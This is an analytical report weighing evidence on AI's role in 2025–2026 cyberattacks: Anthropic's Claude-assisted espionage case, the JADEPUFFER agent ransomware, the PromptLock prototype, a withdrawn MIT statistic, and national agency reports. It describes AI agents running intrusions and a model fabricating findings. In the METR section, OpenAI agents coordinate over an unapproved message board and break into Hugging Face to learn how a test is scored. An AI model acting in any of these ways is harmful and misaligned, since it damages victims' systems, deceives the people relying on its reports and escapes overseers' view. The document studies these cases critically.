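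The percentage also depends on what one counts. In a hypothetical attack, people spend 20 hours choosing the target and preparing, then agents run for 15 hours and issue 10,000 commands. AI did "most of the work" if one counts commands, since it issued all of them, but not if one counts hours (43%) or decisions about whom to attack (none).

Critics objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, so other defenders couldn't search their own networks for the group or connect the case with attackers they already tracked. Critics also pointed out that the group had relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so little about the attack was technically new. Anthropic also overstated the attack's speed in the post announcing the report, first writing that it involved thousands of requests per second, then correcting this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

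A company that sells a model may benefit from describing it as powerful, but Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. This admission makes Anthropic's account more credible, and the need for checking is evidence against the claim that the model worked alone.

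Anthropic says it notified the victims and the authorities, who could compare parts of its account with their own records. Outsiders still can't check the 80–90% figure. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't measure uplift, because a state-sponsored group might have broken into the same organisations with more staff. Claude probably let the group attack more targets at once.

### Ransomware run by a model

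In July 2026, the security company Sysdig announced what it called the first documented ransomware attack by an AI agent, which it named JADEPUFFER. Michael Clark, who directs threat research there, told CyberScoop that the model's own decisions had driven the attack from start to finish, "rather than a human at the keyboard".

The agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, a framework for building AI applications, then reached a server running a company's live database. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reports that it stole credentials, wiped the database and left a ransom demand the victim could never meet.

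Comments in the attack code were one sign that a model was involved. They described the code's purpose in plain language and identified the most valuable databases. Language models add such comments by default and criminals seldom do, so the comments are good evidence that a model wrote the code. They are weaker evidence that a model decided when to run it, since a person could have copied the code from a chatbot and run it themselves.

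The impossible ransom demand could be another sign. Extortionists usually want victims to believe that paying will bring their data back, so this demand may mean that nobody was supervising the agent. But human attackers have also deleted databases and then demanded money for data they no longer had.

Later accounts were more careful about what the agent did alone. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *JADEPUFFER* (2026), describes it as autonomous "after initial deployment", so a person may have set it up and given it a goal. McCann (2026), in *Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered*, credits the agent with the "technical, end-to-end execution" of the attack. With those limits, the case supports the claim that AI did most of the work, but not the claim that it made a new kind of attack possible, at least for the initial break-in, because the Langflow flaw had been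 in the CVE catalogue since 2025.

### Two claims that needed correcting

Before Sysdig made its claim, the security company ESET (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET's researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. According to SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real*, the program contained fixed prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which wrote new scripts each time the program ran.

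PromptLock turned out to be a research prototype. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, built it with colleagues to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. On September 3, ESET added a correction to its announcement, saying the news supported its belief that PromptLock was a proof of concept and not malware that criminals were using. ESET still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

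ESET was right that the code was meant to use a model, since prompts inside a program are about the best evidence there can be of that intent. But the code's existence did not show that anyone had used it in an attack, though readers of the announcement could easily infer that. A sample on VirusTotal is not evidence of a victim, because anyone can upload a file there, including the researchers who wrote it. OpenAI's account logs would not have settled the matter either, because users can run gpt-oss-20b on their own machines.

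The other correction concerned a figure in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), a working paper from MIT's business school and the company Safe Security. The paper put the share of ransomware attacks that are "AI-driven" at 80%. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, the more exact figure inside the paper was 80.83% of recorded ransomware events, which it attributed to attackers who use AI.

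An attack by a group that uses AI is not necessarily an AI-driven attack. Suppose five gangs carry out 1,000 attacks in a year. The four busiest carry out 808 of them, and each of those four has used a chatbot to polish a ransom note. Gangs that use AI are then responsible for 80.8% of the attacks, though AI may have played no part in any of the break-ins.

Practitioners criticized an MIT-linked paper on AI-powered ransomware in October 2025. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", and Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, noted that none of the US government advisories the paper cited as evidence mentioned AI. According to Techzine, critics also complained that the paper referred to malware projects that had been inactive for years and didn't make clear how the researchers had established that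 AI was involved.

Beaumont also drew on his own work, writing that incident response companies still find the classic ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices at the edge of a network (quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*). This is a good argument that the attacks are not a new kind, but a weaker argument that they don't involve AI, because an attacker can use a model to exploit an unpatched device, as JADEPUFFER's operator apparently did nine months later. Still, Siegel and colleagues had made the claim, so they were responsible for supporting it. MIT took the paper offline by October 31 and gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

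### An investigation by outsiders

In these cases the company that made the claim also held most of the evidence. But after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, two staff members of the independent evaluator METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what its agents had done.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated a multi-day attack through an unapproved message board. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how a test was scored rather than to steal its answers, and no human attacker gained any uplift.

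The finding about motive differs from OpenAI's first explanation, which The Decoder reported in July, that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a benchmark. METR had limited time, and the investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to see anything. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's work. A similar visit to Anthropic could have tested the 80–90% figure without making the logs public.

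### What agencies reported in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the argument had moved from individual cases to the total number of attacks. On November 3, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was helping people find software flaws much faster, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. On November 24, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

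The two statements are compatible. Attackers may have switched to AI without carrying out more successful attacks, or new reports may have come in between the two statements. The second statement is based on reports from organisations in several sectors of incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model run hacking tools by itself. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, writes that some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for later work by agents or people. These reports are direct evidence that attackers used AI, but Martin's account includes no figure for the size of the rise.

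Japan has figures on data leaks but much less direct evidence that AI was involved. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (2026) counted the reports it received of personal data leaked through unauthorised access. There were 166 in April, 163 in May, 185 in June, 212 in July, 235 in August and 303 in September. In the first 16 days of October there were 830, or about 52 a day, roughly nine times the daily rate from April to June.

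The commission's table sorts the reports by month and by the number of people affected, but doesn't record how the attackers got in. The judgement about AI comes from Japan's National Cybersecurity Office, which considers it highly likely that attackers used AI to survey targets and break in, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office describes attackers who search websites exhaustively for a way in, then find the database and take personal data fairly quickly. This evidence from timing and volume fits AI agents well, but it would also fit a criminal group with good scripts. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) is suitably cautious in writing that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI.

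The FBI's warning of December 5 has the most technical detail. It dates the campaigns to "at least October 2026" and draws on the bureau's investigations and reports from victims. It also lists material associated with the attackers' infrastructure, including scripts for testing logins and trying out stolen passwords. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence" because a presidential order directs agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

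The FBI named no victims or culprits in the announcement. Skinner reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, but gives no number. The agencies did not describe attacks carried out without people. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of press coverage, people still choose the targets and supervise the tools.

ThreatRoundup gives one number, a count of ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. A survey found 8,427 between June and late November, and 7,596 first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub had removed the tool on October 8. The tool clearly spread, but the count can't be converted into a number of attacks, because some panels belong to researchers and red teams and a single panel could launch no attacks or hundreds.

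### Why a rising count doesn't establish AI's share

One attack can produce many reports. If someone steals personal data that a Japanese company gave to a contractor, both the company and the contractor may report the theft. On November 13, an attack on KARTE, a customer data service, caused data breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company reported it separately, that attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission had received from April to mid-October.

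The same article describes a private survey that counted 237 data breach cases in all of November. The regulator received more than three times as many reports in half of October. The two figures cover different months and very probably use different units.

Reported breaches can also rise because people look harder for them. On October 6 a Japanese minister publicly warned about leaked data, and on October 9 the government told businesses to check their web systems. Some companies may have discovered older break-ins as a result. Officials issued the warnings because breaches were already increasing, so the warnings can't explain the whole rise, but they could have added to it. The commission's figures are also preliminary and may change as companies file their final reports.

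Even a perfect count of attacks would not show how much AI contributed to them. Suppose a country has 100 attacks in June, none with AI, and 100 in October, 80 with AI, because the same criminals have switched tools. AI's share has risen to 80%, but the number of attacks hasn't changed. Suppose instead that October has 300 attacks and investigators find traces of AI in only 20. Unless many attackers hid their use of AI, something else probably explains most of the increase, such as a newly published flaw in popular software.

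Agencies in three countries described a similar change in the same few months of late 2026, and two of them connected it with the same tool, which had appeared in July. This is reasonable evidence that AI contributed to the rise, but its share of Japan's ninefold increase is unknown.

### Faster and cheaper attacks are still uplift

The NCSC's November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), can seem to contradict itself. As Martin reports, the agency wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools the agents run "provide no new capability" that a typical attacker would lack. But it also wrote that the frameworks contribute to "an uplift in capability".

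The NCSC found no new kind of attack, because the agents run familiar tools against familiar flaws. But it also found that agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. These advantages amount to uplift, mainly in throughput.

Making each attempt cheaper can lead to many more successful attacks, even if the success rate stays the same. In an invented example, a criminal has $1,000 to spend, and each attempt by hand costs $100 and has a 2% chance of success. The money buys 10 attempts and an average of 0.2 successes. If an agent cuts the cost to $5 per attempt, the same money buys 200 attempts and an average of four successes.

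The NCSC also found that the agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect. This should lower their chance of success against anyone watching for attacks. If the noise halved that chance in the example, the criminal would still expect two successes, ten times as many as by hand. The agency recommends ordinary good practice, which would have prevented nearly every attack it had seen because the flaws are old ones.
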